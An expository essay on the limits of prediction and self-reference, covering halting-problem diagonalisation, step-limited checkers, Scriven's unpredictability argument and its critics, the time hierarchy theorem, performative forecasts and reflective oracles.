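The standard answer is to translate between the languages. Let D be a function that assigns each L program a colour, red or blue, that differs from whatever the program prints when given its own text. No L program computes D, because it would print the wrong colour when given its own text. If an M program computed D, we could translate it into an L program that prints the same thing for every input. That L program would also compute D, which is impossible, so no M program computes D. No M program can decide whether L programs halt either, because we could use it to compute D.

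Hehner accepts that B prints the same outputs as the M program but denies that B computes D. As an example, he asks, "Can an L program correctly answer 'no' to this question?" The same output, "no", is wrong when printed by a program in language L but right when printed by one in language M.

This comparison fails because the correct answer to his question depends on who gives it, whereas the colour D assigns to a text is the same no matter who asks. If two programs print the same colours for the same texts, either both match D or neither does. The objection therefore doesn't affect the standard result, which holds for every pair of languages that can simulate each other, including all the usual ones.

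Hehner's claim does hold when M is more powerful than L. In Stoddart's example, a program uses n bits of memory, and a monitor with n extra bits counts the program's steps up to 2ⁿ, by which time the program has either stopped or repeated a state. A larger machine can therefore decide whether programs on a smaller one halt, but nobody has built a computer that can do this for ordinary programs with unlimited memory.

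*Paradoxes Are Not Contradictions* (2026) takes up the objection again. It accepts that the paradoxical programs are logically well formed, but argues that we should exclude them before asking whether a halting detector exists. This would exclude some ordinary programs. For example, if a detector answers "does not halt" for every program, its defiant program runs the detector, gets that answer and stops. This program is no more paradoxical than any other program that stops after a few steps. If we exclude it only for this detector, the detector is still wrong about every other program that halts.

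### A theorem that assumes too much

*Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (Altman, 2026) does have an inconsistent specification. It considers a sequence of machines, each of which accepts or rejects strings of 0s and 1s of a fixed length. The lengths are 2, 4, 16 and so on, each being 2 to the power of the one before. The task is to predict which strings each machine rejects, except that the correct prediction for a machine that accepts nothing is the empty set. Altman claims that no program can do this for every machine. From this he derives P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

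However, the definitions make prediction possible, because each machine has only finitely many strings to read and Altman assumes that it always gives an answer. A predictor can run the machine on all its strings and record the results, which takes 65,536 runs for the third machine. Later machines would take far too long in practice, but Altman's definition of a predictor sets no time limit.

His proof assumes that every machine in the sequence always answers. To apply the recursion theorem, he also assumes that the sequence includes all programs. Both can't be true, because some programs never stop. The contradiction in his proof comes from these two assumptions, not from the predictor, and the paper does not establish P ≠ NP.

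If we drop the assumption that every machine answers, the ordinary diagonal argument applies, and no total detector can decide for every program whether it will accept a given string, which is a case of Rice's theorem. If we instead keep that assumption and drop the claim that the sequence includes all programs, the predictor that tries every string is correct.

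## Can the detector and the program that copies it both finish?

A detector that works only by simulation can't return a verdict on a program that runs the detector on itself, because each simulation starts another. This happens whether the program would obey the verdict or defy it. A faster computer would start each simulation sooner but still never finish.

The regress ends if each program has some chance of stopping without a simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' code. One such program, devised by Oesterheld in 2019, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other player's program and cooperates only if that program cooperates in the simulation. When two of these programs play each other, each simulated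 program may start another simulation, but the chance of stopping is the same at every level. If ε is 5 per cent, there are 19 nested simulations on average, and the chance of more than 100 is about 0.6 per cent.

This method fails if each program must simulate two others. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.9 here, so they multiply faster than they stop. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε sets how deep the simulations can go, and every program passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates.

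Random stopping lets a detector finish but doesn't make it accurate. Suppose the deletion checker immediately answers "it will not delete a file" in 5 per cent of cases, and otherwise simulates the program and reports what happened. If the program runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the verdict, each simulation reverses the answer of the checker run inside it. The checker then answers "it will delete a file" about 49 per cent of the time, and the program deletes the file about 51 per cent of the time. A separate run of the checker is right slightly less than half the time, and the run inside the program is always wrong.

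### Setting limits on both sides

A step limit also ends the regress. Suppose the checker simulates a program for up to 1,000 steps, answers "yes" if the program deletes a file in that time, and answers "no" otherwise. Suppose also that simulating one step takes 10 steps of work, and that the program needs 200 steps to rebuild its code.

If the program has plenty of time, it can run this checker on itself and do the opposite of the verdict. The checker simulates the program's first 1,000 steps. The simulated program spends 200 steps rebuilding its code and 800 running its own copy of the checker, which is enough to simulate 80 steps of a further copy of the program, while that copy is still rebuilding its code. The simulated program has not deleted a file by step 1,000, so the checker answers "no". The real program gets this answer after about 10,200 steps and then deletes a file.

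Now suppose that the program has to act by step 900, because someone will then shut it down. After rebuilding its code, it has time to run only 700 of the checker's 10,000 steps, so it needs a fallback, such as deleting the file at step 900 if there is still no verdict. The checker's simulation reaches step 900, finds the deletion and correctly answers "yes". This takes the checker about 9,000 steps, so if its computer is only as fast as the program's, the answer comes long after the program has deleted the file. If the checker's computer is a hundred times faster, the answer comes when the program has taken only 90 steps.

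A longer limit would let the checker predict the first program as well. If the checker simulates 20,000 steps, it finds the deletion just after step 10,200. But a new program that contains this longer checker can defy it in about 200,200 steps. The table shows what happens when a program tries to run the checker on itself and do the opposite:

| Checker's limit | Program's deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
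| 1,000 steps | 900 steps | The program runs out of time and the checker is right |
| 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps | The program uses its fallback and the checker uses its default |
| 1,000 steps | 20,000 steps | The program gets the verdict and the checker is wrong |
| 20,000 steps | 20,000 steps | The program runs out of time and the checker is right |
| 20,000 steps | 300,000 steps | The program gets the verdict and the checker is wrong |

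With a limit of 1,000 steps and a deadline of 5,000, the checker's default answer of "no" is right if the program's fallback happens to be to keep the file, and wrong if it is to delete it. A program can also fool this checker without running it, by waiting until step 1,001 to delete the file.

A program that must finish within 1,000 steps cannot compute the checker's verdict on itself and then do the opposite in time, however efficient its code. The checker simulates the whole run of any such program, so its verdicts on these programs are always correct. If one of them could do the opposite of its verdict in time, that verdict would be wrong.

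### Scriven's proof

Philosophers argued about the human version of this problem in the mid-1960s. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, began with predictions that can fail because people hear them, such as George Gallup's forecast that Dewey would win the US presidential election. Scriven noticed that people can also react to a prediction nobody has announced. A driver whose insurer turns him down because of his record can infer that the insurer expects another accident, and he may then drive more carefully.

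Scriven calls a person contrapredictive if proving the predictor wrong is worth more to her than anything she could gain by choosing on the merits. Such a person can choose at random among her n options, which gives the predictor a 1 in n chance of being right. She is then only as unpredictable as the best random device she can find. She can also replicate the prediction, by working it out from the information the predictor has, and then violate it. If she succeeds, the predictor has no chance of being right.

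The proof that this makes her unpredictable has three conditions:

1. She chooses rationally between at least two options, each of which she is able to take.
2. She is contrapredictive towards this predictor.
3. She knows what information the predictor has, and she can calculate everything it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will choose a particular option. She works out the prediction (the third condition) and chooses something else (the second), so the prediction is false. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction. He adds that contrapredictive motivation is "a simple matter to program" into a computer, and a program with this motivation is the defiant program.

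Scriven argues that the predictor can't solve this by expecting her to do the opposite. With many options, ruling out one tells him very little about what she will do. Even with two, she can replicate the revised prediction too. An observer watching both of them might predict everything, but only if she doesn't know what the observer knows or doesn't mind the observer being right. With n options, she can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong at once, by taking an option that none of them has named.

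Critics might also say that someone who knew everything about her would make a prediction that she could not act against. Scriven replies with an experiment on himself. Somebody announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After two rounds, the chance that neither guess matched is one in four, and it halves with each further round. This is good evidence that a person can act against a prediction she has been told, but not that she can work out in time a prediction she hasn't been told, which Scriven's third condition assumes.

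### The Compatibility Premise

In 1966 two Harvard philosophers, Lewis and Richardson, replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that this assumption was the weak point. They call the person who replicates and violates predictions the avoider. They point out that the predictor's failure matters only if the predictor is as good as possible. Otherwise the argument shows only that this predictor could not predict this avoider. So the predictor needs perfect knowledge of the facts and laws, perfectly reliable reasoning, and enough calculation to finish. The avoider needs the same things to replicate the prediction. Scriven states these conditions for the avoider but not for the predictor.

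Even with perfect knowledge and reliability, the predictor and the avoider may not both be able to do enough calculation. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's work, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumes that some pair of amounts would let each finish, given how much the other calculates. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise.

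They draw two diagrams to explain it. The vertical axis shows how much calculation is available to the predictor and the horizontal axis how much is available to the avoider, so each point is a possible contest. In one region the predictor has enough to finish, and in another the avoider does. In the first diagram these regions overlap in the upper right, where both have a lot of calculation available. The Compatibility Premise is true there, and Scriven's argument works. In the second diagram the regions never meet, however much calculation both have. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction and the predictor succeeds. If the predictor doesn't finish, he can only guess, and the avoider wins if she can duplicate the guess. If neither can do what they need to, it is "guess against guess".

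The deletion checker gives a diagram of the second kind. The checker's simulation covers the program's whole run only if the checker's limit is at least as large as the program's deadline. The program can finish its copy of the checker only if its deadline is more than ten times the checker's limit. No limit and deadline meet both requirements. In the strip between the two regions, neither the simulation nor the copy finishes. A 1,000-step limit with a 5,000-step deadline falls in this strip.

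Lewis and Richardson compare the two requirements to those of two countries that each want enough weapons to match the other. Some pair of levels may satisfy both countries, but if none does, each increase by one leads to an increase by the other. The comparison comes from Lewis F. Richardson's mathematical study of arms races.

They think the premise is easy to miss because the sentence "Both can in principle do enough to finish" is ambiguous. It can mean that for any avoider there is a predictor that can do enough calculation to finish, and that for any predictor there is such an avoider. This is true, and the 20,000-step checker and the program that defies it are examples. The sentence can also mean that a single predictor and a single avoider can both do enough against each other. Scriven needs this second meaning, which doesn't follow from the first.

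Lewis and Richardson say they can find no reason to accept the premise, and they count the fact that it leads to Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it. Their use of "finish" strengthens this argument, which may otherwise look circular. A predictor who finishes has a valid prediction, and an avoider who finishes makes it false, so if both finished, the same prediction would be valid and false. Both calculations can end if the predictor's ends without a prediction, as when a detector answers UNKNOWN. But then the predictor hasn't finished in this sense, and someone who could calculate more might still predict the same avoider.

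Lewis and Richardson do accept a weaker conclusion, that for any predictor there is some possible avoider he can't predict. They say Scriven wants to show that there is some avoider no predictor can predict. Scriven's text supports both readings. He makes the stronger claim when he says that even the greatest possible knowledge of a person would provide no grounds for a prediction. But he also compares his result to Kurt Gödel's theorem that every system of arithmetic of a certain kind leaves some formula unprovable. As Scriven notes, there is no single formula that every system fails to prove, and strengthening a system just produces a new unprovable one. Likewise, he says, more knowledge makes new predictions possible and others impossible. This is very close to the weaker conclusion that Lewis and Richardson accept.

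### An avoider without limits

Scriven could avoid relying on the premise by supposing that the avoider has no limit on how much she can calculate. She can always do more calculation than the predictor, so she puts off her choice until she has either replicated the prediction or found out that the predictor can't finish. Lewis and Richardson agree that no predictor with a finite limit could predict her.

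But they deny that an avoider could have no limit at all, though they accept that her limit could be arbitrarily high. If the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor, and neither will stop before finishing. If one of them finishes, the other can eventually finish too, which makes the Compatibility Premise true. If the premise is false, neither ever stops, so an unlimited avoider must be able to calculate forever, which they say is impossible even in principle. They also note that Scriven gives the avoider a deadline, so she would need infinite speed rather than infinite time.

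Computer scientists usually allow programs that run for ever, so they need not accept that endless calculation is impossible. The argument also works without that step. If an unlimited program runs an unlimited simulation of itself, neither finishes, which is the original regress. The program never makes a choice, so it never acts against a prediction. The avoider must also find out that the predictor can't finish, which is harder than it looks. If the predictor has a known limit, she can run his calculation up to that limit. If he has none, she has to work out whether a calculation will ever stop, and no general method can do that.

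### A prediction with a fixed date

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that speed has nothing to do with the problem. Their argument concerns embedded predictors, which are part of the world they predict, rather than imagined predictors outside it. In their version, the predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a fixed time. The agent then reads the slip and, at a fixed later time, does the opposite. Either number will be wrong, however fast the predictor calculates.

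They think that Lewis and Richardson have in mind a race between predictions and reactions. The predictor makes a second, secret prediction that takes the agent's defiance into account, the agent discovers it and changes her mind, and so on until the moment of action. Rummens and Cuypers consider three forms of this race:

- If both sides calculate at a finite speed, the result depends on who is faster. But we can always imagine a faster agent, so every predictor still fails in some situation.
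- If both are infinitely fast, the predictions switch between 0 and 1 without ever settling. The predictor has to fall back on a default answer, which the agent defies.
- If only the predictor is infinitely fast, he can always make the last move. But the faster the agent is, the closer this move must come to the action itself. He succeeds only by waiting until the agent has no time left to react, which is hardly a prediction.

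A fixed date rules out all three, because it always leaves the agent some time to react after the predictor commits himself. This answers Lewis and Richardson only if the agent sees the prediction, because reading a number on a slip of paper and reversing it takes almost no calculation. Scriven's agent has to replicate the predictor's work instead, and a fixed date doesn't guarantee her enough time for that.

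Suppose the checker for the program with the 900-step deadline runs on a computer a hundred times faster, and commits to "yes" when the program has taken 90 steps. The program still has 810 steps left. If the checker writes its answer where the program can read it, the program can keep the file and prove the checker wrong. If the program has to work out the answer by running the checker itself, it needs about 10,000 steps and will miss its deadline. Rummens and Cuypers say that the difference between their version and Scriven's isn't really significant, since in both the action depends on the prediction. But in Scriven's version, the action depends on the prediction only if the agent can calculate quickly enough.

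More calculation would not help the predictor when the agent sees the prediction. He can easily work out that the agent will choose whichever of 0 and 1 he doesn't write. He may even know that he will write 0 by default and that the agent will therefore choose 1. But he still can't write a correct answer, because if he wrote 1 instead, the agent would choose 0.

### The time hierarchy theorem

A mathematical theorem underlies the contest between the checker and the program. Hartmanis and Stearns published it in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965), three months before the journal received Lewis and Richardson's reply, which doesn't mention it. They classified endless sequences of 0s and 1s by how many steps a Turing machine needs to print the first n digits. They proved that if one time limit grows faster than the square of another, some sequence can be printed within the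 larger limit but not within the smaller one. Machines with more time can therefore do things that machines with less time can't, a result computer scientists call the time hierarchy theorem.

The square comes from the cost of simulating one machine on another, and later proofs use a more efficient simulation. In its modern form, the theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about texts of length n. It can be stated as follows, for all ordinary time limits r and t:

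**If r(n) × log r(n) grows more slowly than t(n), some question is answerable in time proportional to t(n) but not in time proportional to r(n).**

Rao (2024), in *Lecture 5*, explains the basic idea, which is that a machine with more resources can simulate every machine with fewer resources and do the opposite. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Diagonalization*, give a version of the proof with particular limits, n and n^1.5:

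1. Let D be a program that takes the text of any program x, of length n, and simulates x running on its own text for n^1.4 steps. If the simulation produces an answer, D gives the opposite answer. If it doesn't, D answers 0. D therefore always finishes within the larger limit.
2. Suppose a program M gives the same answers as D in time proportional to n. Simulating M takes at most some constant times n × log n steps, which is less than n^1.4 for all sufficiently long texts.
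3. We can make M's text as long as we like by adding lines that do nothing. When D receives a long enough version of M, it finishes the simulation and gives the opposite of M's answer. So M doesn't give the same answers as D after all.

Suppose the constant in step 2 is 10 and the logarithm is base 2. A text of one million characters is then long enough, since simulating M takes about 200 million steps and D allows 251 million. D is like the program with a 20,000-step deadline, which can run the 1,000-step checker to the end and reverse its answer. Like the checker, D also has a default, so it always gives an answer.

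The theorem ignores constant factors because, as Hartmanis and Stearns also proved, one can replace any machine with another that takes half as many steps. The new machine stores two of the old machine's symbols in each square of its tape and does in one step what the old machine did in two. Repeating this gives a machine four times as fast, then eight times, and so on. Comparing exact step counts therefore means little unless both machines have the same design.

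### Predicting agents that have a time limit

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) uses the same method to prove a result about prediction. He considers "deciders", programs that answer yes or no to a question. Each decider has a time limit T, which depends on the lengths of its code and of the question. If it hasn't answered by then, its answer counts as no.

The time limit makes prediction possible, because a predictor can always run the decider until it answers or its time is up. Lloyd asks whether a predictor could do this faster for every decider. Suppose one could predict any decider's answer to any question within that decider's own time limit. Then we can build a decider g that takes the code of any decider, uses the predictor to predict that decider's answer to its own code, and gives the opposite answer. Since the predictor finishes within the limit,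 so does g. (Reversing the answer takes a little extra time, but the method for halving the number of steps can make up for this if T grows faster than the length of the text.) When g receives its own code, it gives the opposite of the predicted answer, so the predictor is wrong. Therefore any general method of predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders do.

This supports Lewis and Richardson for agents that are programs. If a predictor is right about every agent with a certain time limit, an agent with that limit can't finish running the predictor's calculation when it would use the result to prove the predictor wrong. Time in the theorem is measured in steps, not seconds, so a predictor on a much faster computer can still answer before the agent acts. In some versions of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing after someone has predicted the choice, the agent instead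 has far more computing power than the predictor.

### Is it harder to predict oneself than to decide?

Lloyd concludes more broadly that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". He says that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it, even for the person deciding. He thinks this explains why people feel free even if physical laws determine what they do, since they can't know what they will decide until they have gone through the process of deciding.

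Lloyd is right that step-by-step simulation can't take fewer steps than the run it simulates. But his theorem shows only that general methods of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. A particular decision may still be easier to predict than to make, and Lloyd describes an example. He and his wife often had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible. His wife always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos, and he always did.

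*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) gives an example of such a shortcut for programs. The program takes a text of any length n, finds the 2ⁿ-th prime, and stops without printing anything. For a text of 20 characters, it must find the 1,048,576th prime. A universal machine would normally simulate all of this work, but we can change it so that it first checks whether its input describes this program and, if so, stops at once with the correct empty output. The same check can cover infinitely many versions of the program that differ only in having extra, unused states.

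A program can use a shortcut of this kind on itself. Suppose that a program spends an hour calculating primes, ignores the result, and then deletes a file. Its programmer can add an instruction at the start that prints "this program will delete a file". The program then correctly predicts its own action almost an hour in advance, with hardly any computation. This refutes the claim that self-prediction always takes at least as much computation as deciding. It is consistent with Lloyd's theorem, because the instruction would be no use for predicting other programs.

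One could argue that the hour of calculation was never part of the decision, and that deciding takes only as long as the quickest way to reach the same answer. This would make the claim true by definition, because any faster way to predict the answer would also be a faster way to reach it, so the time needed to decide would fall to match.

Krumm and Müller conjecture that a universal machine can reproduce the output of most programs only by simulating them more or less step by step, even with unlimited time. In their example, a cook named John makes an omelette with maple syrup one morning because he remembers his late Canadian wife. A computer locked in a safe has a complete description of John from the night before and calculates what he will make. Krumm and Müller argue that it makes no difference to John's freedom whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast. They care whether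 the calculation has to include something that corresponds to his memories and feelings. However, John can't defy a prediction that arrives after breakfast.

They could not prove the conjecture, or even find a satisfactory way to state it. To say that one machine contains a simulation of another, we need a rule for reading the second machine's state from the first machine's memory. If the rule can do too much computation, even a machine that only counts its own steps seems to simulate every program, because the rule can take the count and run the program for that many steps. If the rule has to be simple, it can miss the simulation in a universal machine that encrypts most of its memory while simulating a program in the ordinary way. So we still don't know how many programs have no shortcut.

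## Which predictions stay true after the program has learned them?

A program that has time to finish its copy of the detector learns the verdict, and line 4 determines whether that verdict is true. We can treat line 4 as a function f from verdicts to actions. If the verdict is v, the program goes on to do f(v), so a correct verdict is a solution of this equation:

**v = f(v)**

Mathematicians call a solution a fixed point of f. Here it means a prediction that remains true after the program has reacted to it. (The fixed point in Rogers's theorem is a program, not a prediction.) For the deletion checker, where "yes" means that the program will delete a file, the four rules give:

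| Line 4 | f(yes) | f(no) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delete | yes | yes | yes |
| Always keep | no | no | no |
| Obey | yes | no | both |
| Defy | no | yes | none |

All four programs run the detector on their own code, but only the defiant one makes a correct verdict impossible. Self-reference alone therefore does not cause a contradiction. Rummens and Cuypers use the same equation in their argument about determinism.

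An agent with more options has more ways to leave the equation without a solution. With three options there are 27 possible rules, and 8 of them have no fixed point. For example, a driver might turn right after hearing the prediction "left", go straight after hearing "right", and turn left after hearing "straight".

The detector is right about the obedient program whichever answer it returns. Even a detector that always returns "no" is right, as is one that always returns "yes", but the file survives only if the answer is "no". A prediction that makes itself true is self-fulfilling, and one that makes itself false is self-defeating. Scriven shortens these terms to "selfups" and "seldeps". His example of a selfup is a president's announcement that there will be a depression.

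A detector that works only by simulation still never returns an answer, but one that searches for proofs can return "yes" because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

### Announcing a probability

If a program tosses a fair coin to decide whether to delete a file, whatever the detector predicts, then "yes" and "no" are each wrong half the time, but "50 per cent" is always right. More generally, suppose the detector outputs a probability p that the program will delete the file, and let f(p) be the actual probability once the program has learned p. The prediction is correct when p = f(p).

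Suppose the detector announces a probability p that the program will delete the file. The program then picks a random number between 0 and 1 and deletes the file if the number is below f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. A higher forecast therefore makes deletion less likely. The program deletes the file 80 per cent of the time if the detector announces 0, and 20 per cent of the time if it announces 1. The forecast is accurate when p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5. If the detector announces 50 per cent, the program deletes the file half the time.

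This works for any reaction without jumps:

**If f is continuous, at least one announced probability is correct.**

The actual probability can't be below the announced one when the detector announces 0, or above it when the detector announces 1. So if f has no jumps, the two must be equal for some announcement from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several numbers announced together, such as the vote shares of five parties.

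A detector can sometimes find the correct number by announcing a rate, observing the program's actual rate, and announcing that rate next. If it first announces 80 per cent, the actual rate is 32 per cent. Announcing 32 gives about 61, and the next two rates are about 44 and 54. Each error is 0.6 times the previous one. But if the actual rate is f(p) = 1 − p when the detector announces p, announcing 80 gives 20 and announcing 20 gives 80. The detector could alternate between them for ever, although 50 would be correct.

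### Elections and markets

Social scientists answered this question for published forecasts before philosophers considered the defiant agent. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. Herbert Simon responded in 1954 with an analysis of election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) responded with one of market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions are continuous and the forecast quantities stay within limits.

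In a made-up wheat market, farmers plant more when they expect a high price, which brings the price down. If they expect a price of P dollars, the actual price will be 12 − 0.5P dollars. Without a forecast, they expect 6 dollars, so the price will be 9 dollars. An economist can correctly predict 9 dollars if she keeps the forecast to herself. If she publishes it and the farmers believe it, the price will be 7.50 dollars. But if she publishes a forecast of 8 dollars and they believe it, the price will be 8 dollars.

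To find this number, she has to know how the farmers will react. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the correct forecast also depends on how much people believe it. If the farmers expect a price halfway between her forecast and their own 6 dollars, she must publish 8.40 instead of 8. Palacio-Vera concludes that a correct forecast may exist without forecasters ever finding it.

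Continuity is also an idealisation, since votes come in whole numbers. Suppose each of a thousand voters abandons a candidate once her forecast share passes some threshold. If every voter has a different threshold, her support falls in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and some forecast will be right to within about that amount. If every voter's threshold is 50 per cent, her support drops from 100 per cent to zero at that point, and every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points.

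Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, and "hermits" if they do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. A crowd of trackers is like the obedient program. If depositors fully believe the forecaster, either "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive" can be a correct public forecast, even if nobody could have predicted the outcome privately.

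Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist if the forecaster uses more than a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

### Can an agent falsify a percentage?

Scriven expected someone to object that his proof covers only exact predictions, and that statistical ones are safe. He replied that an agent can falsify those just as easily. If the predictor says the agent will choose from the first half of her options r per cent of the time, she can choose from that half 100 − r per cent of the time.

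But this is the rule f(p) = 1 − p, and it fails when r is 50 because the agent then acts exactly as predicted.

She can repair the rule by making the program's response switch abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the program deletes the file whenever the announced probability of deletion is 0.5 or less, and keeps it otherwise. An announcement of 0.5 or less makes the true probability 1, and any higher announcement makes it 0. No announcement is correct, so Scriven is right about an agent who hears an exact number and reacts this sharply.

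The forecaster can respond by choosing the number at random. Suppose he announces 0.50 slightly more than half the time and 0.51 otherwise. The program deletes the file after every 0.50 and keeps it after every 0.51. With the right proportions, the average forecast and the overall rate of deletion are both about 50.5 per cent. His record is therefore accurate if 0.50 and 0.51 are treated as the same forecast, even though each is badly wrong when checked separately.

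Perdomo proves a general result of this kind. The forecaster's record must pass a chosen set of statistical tests, which can compare forecasts with outcomes overall or within particular groups of people. For many useful sets of tests, an efficient method finds a randomised forecaster that passes them approximately, however abruptly people's reactions change with the forecast. The method doesn't require those reactions to be known in advance, because it uses people's responses to earlier forecasts. After n observations, the forecaster's error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. This goes beyond the 1954 papers, which proved that correct forecasts exist but gave no efficient way to find them. The agent can still falsify each individual announcement, so Perdomo's result doesn't refute Scriven.

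### Reflective oracles

Another solution is to give the program only a yes-or-no answer about its probability, and to let that answer be random at the threshold. Suppose the program checks whether its probability of deleting the file is greater than 0.5, then keeps the file if the answer is "yes" and deletes it if the answer is "no". If each answer comes up half the time, the program deletes the file with probability exactly 0.5. Neither answer then misstates which side of the threshold the probability is on, because the probability equals the threshold.

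Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, showed that one oracle, again an imaginary device, can answer all such questions consistently. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can toss coins and can consult the same oracle. Each question names a machine M and a fraction p, and asks whether M will output 1 with probability greater than p. If M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

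- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than p, it always answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Each answer is independent of earlier ones, even if a machine repeats the question.

The defiant machine queries the oracle about whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes, every valid reflective oracle must answer this query "yes" or "no" with equal probability. If the oracle answered "yes" less than half the time, the machine would output 1 more than half the time, and the rules would require the oracle to answer "yes" every time. If it answered "yes" more than half the time, the machine would output 1 less than half the time,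 and the rules would require "no" every time.

How often the oracle must answer "yes" depends on the machine. If the defiant machine's threshold is 0.3, the oracle must answer "yes" 70 per cent of the time, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3. Another machine might query the oracle a hundred times with a threshold of 0.5 and output 1 only if every answer is "no". The oracle must then answer "yes" about 0.7 per cent of the time, so that all hundred answers are "no" with probability one half.

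The proof that a reflective oracle exists looks for a fixed point covering all machines at once:

1. Give every machine, in every state it could be in, a number between 0 and 1 for its probability of outputting 1. Give every question a number for the probability that the oracle answers "yes".
2. Revise each machine's number by looking one step ahead. If the machine stops with output 1 or 0, that is its new number. If it takes an ordinary step, it gets the old number of the state it reaches. If it tosses a coin or asks the oracle, it gets the average of the old numbers for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
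3. Revise each question's number by comparing the machine's old number with p. The new number is 1 if the machine's number is greater, 0 if it is smaller, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
4. Find a set of numbers that these revisions can leave unchanged. Its numbers for the questions define a reflective oracle.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that allow a range of results instead of one, guarantees that the set in step 4 exists. The defiant machine's reaction jumps at the threshold, and the free choice in step 3 fills the gap. Fallenstein and colleagues use a version of the theorem for infinitely many numbers because there are infinitely many machines. Their oracle also answers questions about machines that may run forever, by assigning the missing probability to one output or the other.

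There is more than one reflective oracle. Suppose an obedient machine queries the oracle on whether the machine will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The machine's behavior is consistent with an oracle that always answers "yes" to this query, one that always answers "no", and one that picks its answer by tossing a fair coin.

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to explain how players in a game can reason about each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player's program simulates the other's, neither finishes. With a shared reflective oracle, each program can instead query the oracle to find which choice has the higher expected payoff. The oracle has to answer at random, and both players choose heads half the time. This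 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. They prove that players who use the oracle this way always reach a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

### Why no program is a reflective oracle

The oracle can give a random answer to the machine that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, because the machine receives only the answer and not the probabilities used to choose it. If the oracle were an ordinary program, another program could calculate those probabilities.

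Suppose some coin-tossing program gave a reflective oracle's answers. We could then write a program d that tosses no coins. It reconstructs its own code and uses it to form the question "Is the probability that d outputs 1 greater than 0.5?" It then runs the oracle program on this question with one possible sequence of coin tosses after another, recording each answer, until it has covered 90 per cent of the probability. If most of that probability leads to "yes", d outputs 0; otherwise it outputs 1.

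Since d uses no randomness, it outputs 1 with probability either 0 or 1, so the oracle program isn't allowed to answer at random. It must answer "yes" if d outputs 1 and "no" if d outputs 0, but d outputs 0 when the answer is "yes" and 1 when it is "no". So no ordinary program can be a reflective oracle.

However, a program can approximate a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates of each answer's probability that converges to the true value. The program can be stopped at any time and its latest estimate used, but it gives no bound on that estimate's error. The halting problem is also limit-computable, because a program can simulate another program, guess "does not halt", and change its guess if the simulation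 stops.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to machines with any finite number of possible outputs. Its program lists all the questions in order. At stage k, the program chooses rounded probabilities for the answers to the first k questions, then runs the machines for k steps to check for violations of the oracle's rules. If it finds no acceptable way to extend its choices to the next question, it goes back and changes earlier choices. Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, and the rounded answers of a true reflective oracle always pass the check. The program therefore goes back to any given stage only finitely often, and its estimates converge.

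A program with enough time to run the same search to the same stage can still find the estimated probability for itself and do the opposite. Wyeth and colleagues also find the theory hard to apply to real players, because it assumes that they all use the same reflective oracle, which is hard to justify. They think this assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts its own future actions.

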